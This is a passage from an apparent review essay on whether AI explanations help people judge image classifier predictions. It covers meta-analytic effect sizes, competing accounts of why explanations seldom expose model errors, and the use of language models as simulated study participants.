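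People who had an AI's predictions and explanations outperformed people working alone by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people who had the predictions without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations, which would be about one percentage point if individuals' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points.

Even this estimate may be too high, because the advantage over predictions alone was only 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in studies with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag left out forward simulation and experiments in which the same people worked under several kinds of support, so the estimate doesn't cover every design in the table. It also covers only overall accuracy, without separating cases where the model's prediction was right from those where it was wrong.

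*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation.

This doesn't conflict with Haag's small effect, because a comparison with people working without AI includes the benefit of the AI's answer. Studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. They also found that crowd workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, which matters here because many image studies recruit crowd workers.

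### Two accounts of why explanations seldom expose errors

Participants' prior knowledge affects both how hard a task is and what an explanation could add. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes emulation tasks, in which people already know the right answer, from discovery tasks, in which they don't. Recognising everyday objects is close to an emulation task, while identifying bird species is a discovery task for most people. In an emulation task, someone who sees the model's label can tell at once whether it is wrong, so an explanation cannot improve that judgement. It may still help developers understand why the model failed.

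For discovery tasks, Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation can't help people recognise errors unless they have some intuitions about the task. The argument runs as follows:

1. The explanation is computed from the model, without access to the right answer.
2. The person already sees the input and the model's prediction.
3. The model contains no information that could improve on that prediction.
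4. The explanation can therefore show how the model behaves, but it provides no further evidence about the right answer or whether the model is wrong.
5. The person has to supply that evidence, for example by knowing that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and sees that a model used the word "basketball" to classify a text as sports. The alien can learn that the model links the two, but cannot tell whether it should.

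The argument is weaker if step 3 is false. It also omits that people don't know everything the model computes. A confidence score comes from the model alone, but low scores often accompany errors, so even the alien could use the scores once it learned of this link. Someone would first have to establish the link by comparing predictions with correct answers. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such information to explanations, such as how accurate the model has been when it relied on a particular feature.

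They also ran an experiment in which 242 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from the person's age and education. An invented AI gave a prediction and highlighted the feature it had supposedly used. People agreed with the AI 54.3% of the time when they could see what the features were, and 70.6% when the features were labeled only A and B.

People who had intuitions were also more willing to accept a prediction when the reason for it matched what they expected. Seventy participants believed that education mattered more than age and that income rose with both. They agreed with the AI 90.7% of the time when its prediction and highlighted feature both fitted these beliefs, and 83.6% of the time when it made the same predictions but highlighted age. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that intuitions helped anyone catch errors.

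Fok and Weld argue that explanations help with decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says a maze has a route to the exit. A person would have to solve the maze to check this, but if the AI draws the route, they can check it quickly by following it. They don't need to know how the AI found the route, so for a single decision Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability.

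Most explanations of image classifiers don't let people verify the model's answer. For example, a highlighted wing doesn't prove that a bird is a lorikeet. Fok and Weld describe two further problems. A plausible explanation for a wrong answer hides the error. If the model is right for a bad reason, the explanation may lead people to reject the correct answer, and even those who don't still have to solve the problem themselves.

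In support, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with the AI did better than either could alone. In the other 24, including Nguyen and colleagues' 2021 experiment and HIVE, explanations never clearly produced that result. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after they knew the results, and none of the five successes involved recognising photographs. In a stronger test, independent judges would rate before the experiment how easily people could verify each answer.

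Some of the image studies fit the verification account well. When a box marks a real fault in a chocolate mould, people can confirm the fault by looking. If the box marks an intact bar instead, that doesn't prove the rest of the mould is sound, just as one blocked route doesn't prove that a maze has no exit. Similarly, photographs of real lorikeets can reveal that a bee-eater has been mislabelled as a lorikeet, but they can't confirm that a similar-looking bird is one.

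Fok and Weld agree with Chen and colleagues that people need enough knowledge of the task to recognise a correct solution, but they disagree about how much that knowledge will help with ordinary explanations. Chen and colleagues hope that people will use it to spot irrelevant features or faulty reasoning. Fok and Weld reply that this seldom works in practice, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible.

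Which account is more useful for images probably depends on how often a wrong label comes with an explanation that looks wrong to the user. Researchers could measure this by showing people the explanations without the labels, asking whether each one looks reasonable, and comparing the answers for right and wrong predictions. If the answers were the same for both, more time or training in reading the explanations would be unlikely to help users catch errors.

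### Simulated participants

Testing so many combinations of explanation, task and baseline on people is expensive. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of one large study of network units at $12,000. Participants in that study saw pictures that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then guessed which of two new pictures would activate it more. Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a program that chose whichever new picture was more similar to the strongly activating ones. Its choices matched people's fairly well for early layers of the network, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but less well for later layers, which are closer to the final label.

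Multimodal language models can take on more varied tasks because they can read instructions, look at pictures and give answers. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 of them as stand-ins for people in adapted versions of five earlier studies. They checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did, without requiring the scores to match. The order is safe if

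$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

where $\mu_i$ is people's average score with explanation $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is how far the model's score is above or below it. In one of the studies, which taught people about blood alcohol levels, participants scored 63.6% with the best explanation and 59.0% in the control group. A model that scored 17 points too high with the explanation and 20 points too high without it would still get the order right. If it scored only 12 points too high with the explanation, it would get the order wrong.

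Across the studies, all the models' rankings tended to agree with people's, but many of the estimates were uncertain. When the task was to improve a classifier's training data, 12 of the 14 models showed some agreement, but only five showed clear agreement. Kenny and colleagues note that rankings are fragile when the differences between explanations are small, as they often are in the image experiments. None of the five studies asked people to judge an image classifier's label, so the results only indirectly support using simulated participants for that task.

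Simulated participants have therefore not replaced people, and most researchers who use them don't propose that they should. *ConSim* describes them as a way to run much larger experiments and choose which explanations to test on people. Kenny and colleagues also recommend them as a complement to user testing. In a different setting, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users of AI agents with real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and concluded that simulated users were unreliable substitutes.

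Accept-or-reject experiments are particularly difficult to run with language models in place of people, because the results depend on human limitations. A model that can identify bird species won't respond to a wrong label as a beginner would, and it doesn't get tired or rush through low-paid questions. Before using models to predict over-reliance, researchers would need to show that the models accept the same wrong labels as people and that explanations shift the models' answers in the same direction as people's.
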